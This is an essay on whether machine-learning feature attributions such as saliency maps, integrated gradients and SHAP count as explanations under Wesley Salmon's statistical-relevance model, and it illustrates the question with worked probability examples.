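# Are feature attributions statistical-relevance explanations?

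## Salmon's statistical-relevance model of explanation

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, called attribution scores, one for each input feature of a machine-learning model. Each score measures how much its feature contributed to one particular output. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a text or the entries on a loan application. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of ways to make models intelligible, groups methods that produce such scores under "feature relevance" and describes them as measuring or ranking each feature's influence on the model's prediction. The output is whatever the model returns for an input, as distinct from the target, which is the real-world label or quantity that the developers trained the model to predict.

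In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues examined such scores for a classifier that sorts photographs into cars and horses. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels. One map had high scores on a photographer's watermark that was specific to one of the two classes in the data. *Feature salience* (2026) retells the case and credits it with much of the belief that attribution maps can reveal what a model has learned, including shortcuts. According to the paper, this belief rests on an assumption, common among developers and users, that a strongly scored part of an image contains something whose probability differs between the classes.

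The highlighted watermark seems to explain why the classifier returned its output. Whether it does depends on what an explanation must contain, and the users' assumption is close to an existing theory in the philosophy of science. In *Statistical Explanation* (1970), an essay he reprinted in a book the following year, Wesley Salmon argued that we explain an event by assembling the factors that make a difference to its probability. Attribution scores that meet this standard explain the output in a definite sense, and if they fall short, we can at least identify where.

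### Hempel's requirement and Salmon's counterexamples

Salmon was writing against Carl Hempel, whose account, first set out with Paul Oppenheim in 1948, was the standard view of scientific explanation. Hempel took an explanation to be an argument whose premises state particular facts and at least one law, and whose conclusion is that the event occurred. Anyone who knew the premises beforehand would have had good reason to expect the event, and for Hempel, understanding why it happened means seeing that it "was to be expected".

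The argument can be deductive, as in the explanation that this crystal turned the flame yellow because it is a sodium salt and all sodium salts turn flames yellow. It can also be statistical. For example, John Jones recovered quickly from his streptococcus infection because he took penicillin, and almost all such infections clear up quickly after penicillin. According to *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, a later history of the debate, Hempel published the first real theory of statistical explanation in 1962. He required that the premises be true, that they entail the conclusion or make it highly probable, that the argument depend on the law, and that no further available evidence change the conclusion's probability.

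Salmon's best-known counterexample meets all of these conditions. John Jones did not become pregnant last year, because he regularly took his wife's birth control pills, and every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy. The premises are true, the conclusion follows, and the general premise is no less lawlike than the one about sodium salts. Yet nobody would accept this as the reason Jones did not become pregnant. Henry Kyburg had given a similar example, in which a sample of table salt dissolves in water after someone has cast a dissolving spell on it, and all salt under such a spell dissolves. Statistical explanations have the same problem. Suppose Jones takes vitamin C for a cold and is well seven days later. Nearly everyone who treats a cold with vitamin C recovers that fast, so by Hempel's conditions the vitamin explains the recovery.

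All these events were already highly probable, and the supposed explanatory fact did not change their probability. Men do not become pregnant, whether or not they take birth control pills. Hempel had considered how probable the event is given the cited facts, but Salmon argued that what matters is whether those facts change its probability.

A condition Hempel added in 1965 does not exclude the vitamin C story. It requires that if we know the case belongs to a narrower class than the one cited, the probability in the narrower class must be the same. The story meets this condition because no narrower class of vitamin takers is known to recover at a different rate. The class it cites is already too narrow, since the class of people with colds would have been enough. Salmon concedes that a small repair, using the largest class that meets the condition, would exclude the bad examples. He disagrees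 more deeply with the demand for high probability, and he needed his own theory to argue against it.

### Statistical relevance and the reference class

Let A be the reference class, the set of cases within which we take a probability, and let B be the attribute we want to explain. A further attribute C is statistically relevant to B within A if and only if

$$P(B \mid A, C) \neq P(B \mid A).$$

Salmon reads these probabilities as long-run frequencies, though he thinks people with other views of probability could adapt the theory without much trouble.

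In Salmon's model, an attribute C is statistically relevant or irrelevant to an attribute B only relative to a class A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with birth control pills. Among men, the probability of pregnancy is zero with or without the pills, so the pills are irrelevant. Among women, the pills change the probability, so they are relevant.

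Any single event belongs to many classes, and its probability varies from one class to another. Salmon's example is the probability that a man named John Smith will still be alive in ten years. The survival rate changes as we narrow the class from humans to Americans, to American men, to forty-two-year-old American men, and to forty-two-year-old American men who work as steeplejacks. It changes a good deal if we add advanced lung cancer, but adding blue eyes or even-numbered licence plates after that would not change it further. Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher of probability who developed much of this apparatus, had advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Narrowness and reliability conflict, however, because a narrower class has fewer cases and so less reliable statistics.

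Salmon's replacement is his reference class rule, which is to choose the *broadest homogeneous* class to which the event belongs. A class is homogeneous for B if there is no way, even in principle, to divide it into parts with different probabilities of B without already knowing which members have B. Suppose we are drawing balls from an urn and B is "red". The draws of a ball "whose color is at the opposite end of the spectrum from violet" would form a subclass in which every ball is red, but we could only pick out those draws by looking at the colour of the ball, so Salmon does not count this as a division of the class. Sorting the draws by which hand made them is allowed.

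So we have to divide the class wherever a relevant division is available, and nowhere else. Irrelevant divisions waste data, because each subclass has fewer cases from which to estimate a frequency. Salmon also argues that they can make the remaining class more mixed. Suppose we divide all samples of all substances into spellbound table salt and everything else. The spell is irrelevant to whether salt dissolves, but dividing this way puts ordinary table salt, which always dissolves, in the same class as sand and gold, which never do. That class is more mixed than the class of everything except table salt would have been.

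Salmon admits that the rule doesn't always settle the matter. He imagines an urn where the frequency of red is 1/4 on prime-numbered draws and 3/4 on even-numbered draws, with no further pattern in either series. The second draw is both prime and even, and nothing in the rule favours one figure over the other. More often the problem is ignorance. Doctors may suspect that something determines which infections respond to penicillin without knowing what it is. Salmon calls such a class epistemically homogeneous. If we know what would divide the class but find it too much trouble to measure, as with the exact forces on a tossed coin, he calls the class practically homogeneous. Attribution methods face a similar problem when someone has to choose what to compare an input with.

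### The full schema

According to Salmon, the person asking for an explanation fixes A, the class in which the inquiry starts, by asking a question of the form "Why is this x, which is an A, also a B?" For example, we ask why this Bunsen flame is yellow, rather than why this thing is yellow, so A is the class of Bunsen flames. The probability of B in A is the prior weight of the event, where "weight" is Reichenbach's word for a probability that we carry over from a class to a single case. The posterior weight is the probability of B in the homogeneous subclass of A to which x belongs.

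The same information can therefore explain an outcome under one question but not under another. Suppose someone asks why a sample of an unnamed substance dissolved in water. Many substances do not dissolve, so the prior weight is well below one, and learning that the sample is table salt raises it to one. If the question is why this sample of *table salt* dissolved, the reference class is homogeneous from the start and no further factor can be relevant within it. Asking why salt dissolves at all is a request to explain a general law, which Salmon treats separately.

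His full statement of what explains the fact that x, a member of A, is also B has these parts:

- a partition of A into cells $C_1, \dots, C_n$, each of them homogeneous with respect to B;
- the probability of B in every cell, $P(B \mid A, C_i) = p_i$, with no two of these probabilities equal;
- a statement of which cell contains x.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the prior probability $P(B \mid A)$ as a separate item. Salmon's own schema omits it, and calculating it from the $p_i$ requires knowing how large the cells are.

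Suppose that only two factors are relevant to quick recovery from a streptococcus infection: whether the patient took penicillin, and whether the strain resists it. These give four combinations. Penicillin does nothing against a resistant strain, and patients who took none recover at the same rate whichever strain they have, so three of the four combinations share one probability of quick recovery. Since no two cells may have the same probability, those three merge, leaving one cell for treated patients with an ordinary strain and another for everybody else. In *Distinctions That Make Differences to Chances*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi defines two configurations of the predictive variables as equivalent if they give the outcome the same probability distribution, and the cells are the classes of equivalent configurations. The schema assigns probabilities to combinations of factors, so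 "took penicillin" has no separate probability of its own.

The schema has to cover every cell, not just the one that holds x, because Salmon wanted an explanation to prepare us to deal with any member of A. We would know which ones to bet on and at what odds. He concluded that explanation and prediction are symmetrical after all, in that the facts that explain an event are the best possible grounds for predicting whether it would occur.

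Salmon denied that an explanation must make the event likely. Suppose two biased pennies are tossed equally often, one landing heads nine times in ten and the other one time in ten, so that the overall probability of heads is 0.5. If a toss comes up heads and we learn that it was made with the penny biased for heads, the weight assigned to heads rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Most people would call that an explanation. If the head came from the other penny, the weight falls to 0.1, but Salmon holds that we have explained this head just as well. It was an improbable result of a kind that occurs with a definite frequency, and if the class of tosses with that penny is homogeneous, there is nothing more to find out. He then adds a fair penny. A head from this penny has a weight of 0.5 both before and after the explanation, and he counts it as explained too, because dividing the tosses by penny is what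 explains the result.

Salmon also proposed a measure of how much a partition achieves, which he called the degree of inhomogeneity of A. It is four times the variance of the posterior weights around the prior weight $p$:

$$4 \sum_i P(C_i \mid A)\,(p_i - p)^2.$$

The factor of four makes the measure range from 0, when A is already homogeneous, to 1, when A is evenly split and the partition determines the outcome in every case. For the game with two pennies it is $4 \times 0.4^2 = 0.64$, and adding the fair penny lowers it to about 0.43. The measure describes the whole class of tosses, so it is the same whichever penny produced the head we were asking about.

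Medicine and physics have cases similar to the pennies. Only people with untreated latent syphilis develop paresis, a late form of the disease, and most of them never do. Citing the syphilis raises the probability of paresis from very low to low, which is enough for Salmon but not for Hempel. When a uranium 238 atom decays in a mixture with the far less stable polonium 214, the fact that it is uranium *lowers* the probability of its decay, and as far as physicists know there is no further factor to find.

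In Salmon's model, the same facts explain an outcome when it occurs and its opposite when that occurs instead, a consequence he knowingly accepted. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* suggests a way to avoid it, which is that statistical theories may explain only probabilities, not individual outcomes. A study of juvenile delinquency would then explain why the rate is higher in some groups than in others, but not why Albert became a delinquent. The entry also questions whether anything outside quantum physics meets the demand for strict homogeneity. Recovery from an infection, for instance, surely also depends on the state of the patient's immune system and any number of other factors.

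Both points seem right about medicine and sociology, but they have less force against a classifier whose complete input determines its output. The probabilities in the cells can then all be 0 or 1, which Salmon treats as the limiting case of his theory. This is not guaranteed for the target, since two photographs or two patients with the same recorded features may well have different labels.

### Screening off

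An obvious objection to a theory built on probabilities, which Salmon takes from Michael Scriven, is that it seems to let symptoms explain events. A sudden fall in a barometer is only a symptom of the drop in atmospheric pressure that brings on a storm. But storms are much more frequent on days when the barometer falls than on days in general, so the fall is statistically relevant to the storm and would seem to explain it.

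Salmon's reply uses another of Reichenbach's ideas. D screens off C from B, within A, if and only if

$$P(B \mid A, C, D) = P(B \mid A, D) \neq P(B \mid A, C).$$

C does not affect the probability of B once D is given, but D still affects it once C is given. Invented figures for a thousand days illustrate this.

| | Barometer falls | Barometer does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread pressure drop | 90 days, 72 with storms | 10 days, 8 with storms |
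| No widespread pressure drop | 50 days, 1 with a storm | 850 days, 17 with storms |

Storms come on 98 of the thousand days, a little under 10 per cent. On days when the barometer falls, they come on 73 out of 140, or 52 per cent, so the barometer is highly relevant. On days with a widespread pressure drop, the rate is 80 per cent whether or not the barometer also falls, so the pressure drop screens off the barometer from the storm. The barometer does not screen off the pressure drop, because among days when the barometer falls, the rate is 80 per cent if the pressure has really dropped and 2 per cent if it has not.

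Under Salmon's screening-off rule, a screened-off factor must give way to the factor that screens it off. Once we partition the days by pressure, we leave out the barometer, which "no longer has explanatory value". He treats measles the same way, with the spots giving way to the virus. He allows that a symptom seems to have some explanatory value until we know it is a symptom. A factor can screen off another without raising the probability by much. The pressure inside the house is a better guide than the barometer, which may be broken, and the pressure over the whole region is better still, since the house may be tightly sealed or the graduate students may be playing a joke. Each better division makes the previous one irrelevant, even if the improvement is small.

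This account uses only probabilities, which was its attraction. It does not quite work, and Salmon partly concedes this with another example. The leading man and leading lady of a theatre company eat the same spoiled food, both fall ill, and the company cancels the performance. The food explains the joint illness and the cancellation does not, so the food should screen off the cancellation, but it usually doesn't. Even if we know that both of them ate the spoiled food, learning that the performance was cancelled makes it more likely that they fell ill. Salmon responds by appealing to experiment. If we bring in substitutes so that the performance goes ahead regardless, or cancel it when everyone is well, the cancellation has no bearing on the illness.

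That seems right, but it relies on the difference between finding that the show is off and *making* it be off, which, as Shalizi points out, the formalism cannot express. Salmon ended the essay by admitting that he would have "serious misgivings" about his account if nobody could analyse causation in statistical terms. He later turned to a theory of explanation based on causal processes.

Whether the watermark is screened off depends on what we take B to be. Let A be the photographs in the data set, and suppose that the watermark appears mainly on pictures of horses. If B is the target, the label "horse", then the watermark is relevant in the way the barometer is, since finding one makes that label more likely. But once we know whether the picture shows a horse, the watermark makes no further difference to the label. The horse screens it off, so by Salmon's rule it drops out of the explanation.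 If B is the classifier's output, the horse may well fail to screen off the watermark, because a classifier that has come to rely on the watermark will return "horse" more often for pictures that carry it than for pictures that don't, even when all of them show horses. The high score on those pixels is the same in both cases, so we can't tell whether it explains anything until we specify whether the question is about the label or the output.

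## Which attribution methods fit Salmon's model

Attribution scores describe the model's output, so B here is the output rather than the target. Whether the scores measure statistical relevance depends on their formula. A gradient saliency map records the slope of the model at the input. Integrated gradients adds up slopes along a line from a baseline, a single other input used for comparison, to the input being explained. SHAP compares average outputs across sets of cases, and under one definition of those averages it uses the same probabilities that Salmon's definition compares.

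### Gradient saliency maps

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented saliency maps as a way to highlight the areas of an image that are "discriminative with respect to the given class". In the notation of *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023), a later paper that uses such maps, the map for an image I and a class c is

$$M_c(I) = \frac{\partial F_c(I)}{\partial I},$$

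where $F_c(I)$ is the probability that the model assigns to class c. Each pixel's score is the rate at which that probability would change if the pixel became slightly brighter.

A large gradient does not make an area statistically relevant to the classes, even if the area is described as discriminating between them. Relevance is relative to a reference class, but the formula uses only the model and one image, so the map would be the same whatever other images existed. Suppose that one corner pixel is black in every photograph in the reference class. Brightening that pixel might still change the classifier's output sharply, which would give the pixel a high score. Yet its being black cannot change the probability of any output within the reference class, because every photograph there shares that feature.

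A feature can also be statistically relevant when its gradient is 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a model with one input and the output $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, which rises with x up to x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0. Suppose that x is spread evenly between 0 and 2 in the reference class. Half of the cases then have an output of 1, so learning that x = 2 raises the probability of that output from 0.5 to 1.

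A defender of gradients could reply that $F_c$ is itself a probability. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the images to which it assigns 0.8 belong to the class. Images with the same predicted probability then form something like Salmon's cells, and the gradient compares the image's cell with the cells next to it. I think this is the best case for reading a gradient as relevance, but it has two problems. It makes B the target instead of the output, and it compares the image with a slightly altered one that may not resemble any photograph in the reference class, whereas Salmon compares a cell with the whole class.

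If B is the label that the classifier returns, the gradient doesn't measure statistical relevance either. A tiny change to a pixel almost never flips a label, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere. A plain gradient of the model's score measures how sensitive the score is to small changes at one point, which can be useful to know but isn't statistical relevance.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues had their own reason for rejecting the plain gradient. If an input and a baseline differ in a single feature and the model returns different outputs for them, they argue, that feature should have a non-zero score. The gradient of min(x, 1) breaks this rule when the input is 2 and the baseline is 0, since the output rises from 0 to 1 and the score is still 0. Their alternative, for an input x and a baseline x′, is

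$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope for feature i along that line, and the formula multiplies it by the feature's change from baseline to input. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 1/2. The feature changes by 2, so its score is 1. For a real network, Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, which is usually accurate to within 5 per cent.

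Integrated gradients divides the difference between two outputs, $F(x) - F(x')$, among the features, where $x$ is the input and $x'$ is a baseline. The features' scores add up to this difference, a property known as completeness. For images, the usual baseline is a black picture, for which the model's score is close to zero, though choosing a baseline is itself a problem.

Integrated gradients still has no reference class. The input and the baseline cannot serve as a class of two, because any feature on which they differ is enough to tell them apart, which makes all such features equally relevant. Integrated gradients gives these features different scores because the model responds differently to them at points along the line between the baseline and the input, and those points are not members of the class.

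Sundararajan and colleagues support their formula with axioms. For example, a feature that the function ignores must score zero, and features that play the same role and have the same values must score equally. They argued that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only integrated gradients satisfies all the axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it gives four new sets of axioms that do single out the method. Which set is right matters little for a comparison with Salmon, because the axioms concern a function, an input and a baseline, not how often any kind of case occurs.

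Attribution scores are easy to mistake for correlations. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a model that classifies questions by the type of answer they call for. The words "how many" had high scores for numeric answers. In a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, "charles" had a high score for a yes/no answer, which they describe as an undesirable correlation. It may well be one, but the score comes from comparing a single question with an all-zero baseline. To find a correlation, we would have to compare how often the model returns "yes/no" for questions that contain "charles" with how often it does so for questions in general.

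One of the axioms, implementation invariance, does fit Salmon's model. It requires that two networks which return the same output for every input also get the same attribution scores. Statistical relevance to the output must meet this requirement, because such networks have the same output probabilities in any reference class. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the watermark map, doesn't meet it. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks, each with two input features, whose outputs always match, but the method scores them differently at the input (3, 1). Its scores therefore cannot measure a feature's statistical relevance to the output.

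### Shapley values in SHAP

SHAP takes its formula from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the payoff of a joint venture among the players when each player's contribution depends on who has already joined. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

To do this, we need to know what the output would be if only some of the features were known. Let N be the set of all d features, and let S be a subset of them. A value function v(S) gives the output that we would expect from knowing only the features in S. The score for feature i is then

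$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the change in the expected output when we add feature i to the features in S. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the fraction in front of it is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering of all the features. The score is therefore the average change from adding feature i, taken over all the orders in which we could add the features.

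Lundberg and Lee give the example of a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has a fever or a cough but not both, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if neither. Take a patient with both symptoms. If we treat a symptom as absent until we count it, fever adds 5 when we count it first and subtracts 3 when we count it after the cough. Its Shapley value is the average, 1, and the cough's is the same. When Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people recruited online to divide up the score, the most common answer agreed more closely with SHAP than with two rival methods. This result supports averaging over orders as a fair way to assign credit, but it doesn't show whether the credit explains anything.

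They also prove that, once we have chosen the value function, the Shapley formula is the only additive one with three properties. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The theorem doesn't tell us which value function to choose. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional value function,

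$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S],$$

the average output among cases that share the input's values for the features in S. This choice, and not the theorem, connects SHAP with Salmon.

### Salmon's probabilities in the Shapley formula

Let A be the population over which we take the averages, and let B be "the model returns class c". Set f equal to 1 when the model returns c and 0 when it returns anything else. The average of such a function over any set of cases is simply the proportion of them for which the model returns c. If $C_S$ is the attribute of sharing the input's values for the features in S, then

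$$v(S) = P(B \mid A, C_S).$$

Write $C_i$ for having the input's value of feature i. Each bracket in the Shapley formula becomes

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = P(B \mid A, C_S, C_i) - P(B \mid A, C_S).$$

When S is empty, the right-hand side is $P(B \mid A, C_i) - P(B \mid A)$, which differs from zero exactly when $C_i$ is statistically relevant to B within A, in Salmon's sense. When S contains some features, the right-hand side is the same comparison within the narrower reference class of cases that share those features.

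Suppose we use SHAP to explain why a classifier returned "horse" for a photograph with both the outline of a horse and the watermark. The classifier returns "horse" only when both are present. In an invented set of a thousand photographs, 360 have both, 90 have only the outline, 40 have only the watermark and 510 have neither. The classifier returns "horse" for 36 per cent of all the photographs, 80 per cent of those with the outline and 90 per cent of those with the watermark.

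| Order | Change from the outline | Change from the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Outline first | 0.36 to 0.80: +0.44 | 0.80 to 1: +0.20 |
| Watermark first | 0.90 to 1: +0.10 | 0.36 to 0.90: +0.54 |
| Average (the SHAP score) | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The SHAP scores add up to 0.64, the difference between 0.36 and 1. In Salmon's terms, 0.36 is the prior weight of the output and 1 is its posterior weight, so SHAP divides this difference among the features. A feature that makes the output less probable has a negative score, and Salmon would count it as relevant too.

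Shapley values come closer to Salmon's model than any other method here, but only the separate terms that are averaged fit it exactly. Salmon never averages relevance over orders, and the average can be zero even when a feature is relevant. If the sickness score were 0 for patients with both symptoms, fever would add 5 when it came first and subtract 5 when it came second. Its Shapley value would be zero even though it changes the output in either order.

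A feature can also have a positive score when Salmon's theory would discard it. Take the thousand days from the barometer example, and suppose that a classifier ignores the barometer and predicts a storm on exactly the 100 days with a widespread pressure drop. The barometer falls on 140 days, and the classifier predicts a storm on 90 of them. On a day when both fall, adding the barometer first raises the probability of a storm prediction from 0.10 to 0.64, while adding it after the pressure changes nothing. SHAP averages these two changes, so the barometer scores about 0.27 and the pressure about 0.63. The barometer therefore gets nearly a third of the credit, even though the pressure screens it off from the output.

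The barometer would score zero under the marginal value function, which draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones. People often use this version in practice. Lundberg and Lee list independence between features as an optional assumption that makes the averages easier to compute. According to Sarpong and Commey, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, uses the marginal version by default. With that default, its results match Salmon's probabilities only if the features are independent.

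The conditional probabilities are also hard to obtain. In a collection of photographs, probably no two share the exact values of even a few dozen pixels, so the narrower reference classes soon contain only the input. This is an extreme case of Reichenbach's conflict between narrow classes and reliable statistics, and a second model is needed to estimate what similar cases would look like. An exact calculation also needs the value function for every subset of the features, which means over a million subsets for 20 features.

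If the output is a number, such as a price, each term is a difference between two averages instead of two probabilities. This is still close to Salmon's model, but SHAP would miss the relevance of a feature that changes the spread of the outputs without changing their average.

### Averaging over noise or over a population

Some variants of the gradient methods do use a distribution. *SmoothGrad* (2017) adds random noise to the input many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) writes this as

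$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where σ sets how strong the noise is. The purpose is to get a clearer picture, since the speckle in a plain gradient map tends to cancel out.

For min(x, 1) at x = 2, the smoothed score is the share of noisy copies that fall below 1, where the slope is 1. That share is about 16 per cent with σ = 1 and about 2 per cent with σ = 0.5. The score is no longer zero, but its size depends on σ, which the user picks, and not on how common low values of x are among real cases.

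These averages do measure a kind of statistical relevance. For normally distributed noise, a standard result known as Stein's lemma implies that the expected gradient for a feature equals

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,E\big[\epsilon_i\, F_c(x + \epsilon)\big],$$

which is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the model's output from that feature among the noisy copies. If it isn't zero, the feature is relevant to the output within the class of noisy copies. The difficulty is that nobody who asks why a photograph came out as "horse" has that class in mind. SmoothGrad therefore belongs with the plain gradient as a measure of sensitivity, though over a neighbourhood instead of at a point.

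GradientSHAP comes closer, because it replaces the single baseline of integrated gradients with a background distribution, a set of inputs drawn from the data, and averages the scores:

$$\phi_i = E_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Here x′ is a random case from the population and α is a random point between x′ and the input. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 2 in the population, the average of min(x, 1) is 0.75, so the GradientSHAP score at x = 2 is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. SHAP gives the same score. In general, GradientSHAP scores and SHAP scores add up to the same total, which is the output for this input minus the average output.

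The two methods can divide that total differently. Sarpong and Commey describe GradientSHAP as an estimator of the expected Shapley value, but an example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows that this can't hold for every model. In the example, the model outputs the smaller of two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the first feature a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, while the Shapley formula gives each of them 1/2. Averaging over the background doesn't remove this disagreement if every case in the background is (0, 0).

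GradientSHAP compares an input with a real population, as a reference class requires, but it does not compute the probability of the output among cases that share a given feature value. It also needs gradients, so, unlike SHAP, it cannot take the returned label as B.

### Whether a theory of explanation applies at all

None of this means that Salmon inspired these methods. Neither Lundberg and Lee's paper nor Sundararajan and colleagues' paper cites him. Lundberg and Lee took their formula from game theory, and Sundararajan and colleagues drew on economists' work on how to share the cost of a joint project. Calling statistical relevance the implicit model of explanation behind SHAP is therefore a reconstruction. Räz (2024), who has himself applied statistical relevance to deep learning, points out in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that fitting a method to a philosophical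 theory doesn't make its results good explanations, because philosophers don't agree on what a good explanation is. The story about John Jones and the birth control pills, for example, fits Hempel's model but doesn't explain why he didn't become pregnant.

Some philosophers think existing theories of explanation apply to neural networks without much trouble. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, discusses the most developed version of this view, by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021). They argue that making a phenomenon more complex never makes it unexplainable. An output can follow deductively from a very long list of laws and facts just as well as from a short one. On their view, one can explain why a network put an image in class c by listing all the network's weights and the input values, and deducing the result. They make similar claims for Hempel's statistical model and for two models based on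 causes and mechanisms, but not for Salmon's statistical-relevance model.

Páez replies that their thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "the explanation" just means whatever produced the output, whether or not anyone can describe it. If it means a true account that someone could give, he thinks the thesis is false because such an account is often unavailable. The weights of a trained network describe one particular object, so they are not laws in Hempel's sense. We also cannot tell which of many equivalent sets of weights produced the output. Under Hempel's statistical model, the explanation would be that a reliable cat detector will very probably return "cat" for a picture of a cat, which only repeats that the detector is reliable. He regards talk of causal processes inside a network as an analogy, because only numbers pass between its nodes.

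The point about equivalent weights seems too strong. Training data may not determine which weights a network ends up with, but a developer who has the finished network can inspect them. Most of these objections also don't apply to statistical relevance, which requires no laws, high probabilities or causal processes. Equivalent networks aren't a problem for it either, since they return the same outputs and so give the same probabilities.

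Another of Páez's objections does carry over. Methods such as LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for randomly altered copies of an input, can pick out different features from run to run, so he doubts that they identify any true correlation. SHAP also relies on random sampling when there are many features, but with more samples its estimate approaches a definite number for a fixed model and population. This resolves the doubt about truth, at least where the conditional probabilities are available, but not Páez's complaint that a correlation leaves out how the network reached its output, which is a demand for mechanism. He would rather drop the word "explanation" and ask whether a method helps people understand a system well enough to use it successfully.

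Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, take a position between the two sides. They list Salmon's 1970 model among the accounts that might bear on attribution methods, but they don't pair methods with accounts one to one, since the same saliency map could support a mechanistic explanation in one study and the discovery of a law in another. In their view, an attribution method's output is typically not an explanation by itself. Researchers have to combine it with what they already know to form an explanatory hypothesis, which they should then make testable. Boge and Mosig are mainly concerned with claims about the world. If a map suggests which features mark a tumour and nobody tests the suggestion with new evidence, doctors could choose treatments that fail or do harm.

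A good test, for Boge and Mosig, is one where the hypothesis H accounts for a new piece of evidence E and its rivals account for E's absence. To measure how well H explains E, they borrow the formula

$$\frac{P(H \mid E) - P(H \mid \neg E)}{P(H \mid E) + P(H \mid \neg E)},$$

leaving aside the background evidence on which every term also depends. It ranges from −1 to 1, and it is zero exactly when E makes no difference to the probability of H. Statistical relevance thus appears in their account as well, but between a hypothesis and its evidence, and the probabilities are degrees of belief instead of Salmon's frequencies.

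The watermark map would need such a test. The classifier might be responding to the watermark or to the grass behind it in most pictures of horses, and either would explain the high scores in that corner of the image. Pasting the watermark onto pictures of cars should produce more outputs of "horse" if the classifier responds to the watermark, and no change if it responds to the grass.

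## What a list of scores leaves out

SHAP scores can be computed from the same probabilities that a statistical-relevance explanation lists, but there are far fewer scores than probabilities. Salmon's schema gives a probability for every cell of the reference class and states which cell the case is in, while SHAP gives one number for each feature of a single input. An attribution is therefore at most a summary of a statistical-relevance explanation, and quite different explanations can have the same summary.

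### A factor that explains but scores zero

Salmon's game uses three pennies, whose chances of landing heads are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The players use each penny equally often, so the overall chance of heads is 0.5. Suppose a model receives two features, the penny and the hand that tossed it, and returns the correct chance of heads. The hand makes no difference to that chance.

If the penny is the fair one, the model returns 0.5, which is also its average output over the whole game. Learning that the penny is fair leaves the expected output at 0.5, whether or not we already know the hand, so the penny's Shapley value is 0. The hand's Shapley value is 0 too.

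Salmon would leave out the hand, since dividing the tosses by hand produces classes with the same chance of heads. He would keep the penny, because dividing by penny produces three classes with different chances, and for him that division explains a head from the fair penny as much as a head from either of the others. We can't tell from the two zeros alone that the hand never matters, or that the penny matters a great deal but here has a value that leaves the output at its average.

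For this one attribute, SHAP follows Salmon's own definition. The chance of heads with the fair penny equals the chance in the whole game, so "tossed with the fair penny" is not statistically relevant to heads. But Salmon explains by giving a whole partition, and he requires its cells to differ from one another; they need not differ from the class as a whole. He also thought we might fairly find an explanation "somewhat inadequate" if the cells that don't contain the case are still mixed.

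Looking at more tosses would help, because the penny's score is 0.4 when the penny is biased towards heads and −0.4 when it is biased towards tails, while the hand's score is always 0. But then we have an attribution for every penny, which amounts to Salmon's list of probabilities with 0.5 subtracted from each.

### Different functions with the same scores

Take two models that each have two binary inputs, a and b. The inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and B is the answer "yes". One model computes exclusive-or, so it answers "yes" exactly when the inputs differ. The other is additive and answers "yes" with probability

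$$0.5 + 0.25(2a - 1) + 0.25(1 - 2b).$$

| Input (a, b) | Probability of "yes", exclusive-or | Probability of "yes", additive |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |

Both models return "yes" with probability 0.5 on average and with probability 1 at (1, 0). In the additive model, learning either input raises the probability by 0.25, in either order. In the exclusive-or model, the first input we learn changes nothing and the second raises the probability from 0.5 to 1, so each input raises it by an average of 0.25 over the two orders. The SHAP scores at (1, 0) are therefore (0.25, 0.25) for both models. Yet the models differ at (0, 1), where exclusive-or returns 1 and the additive model returns 0.

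Any method that divides up the total and gives equal credit for equal roles would produce the same scores as the Shapley formula. In each model, the two inputs play equal roles and the total is 0.5, so each input must get 0.25.

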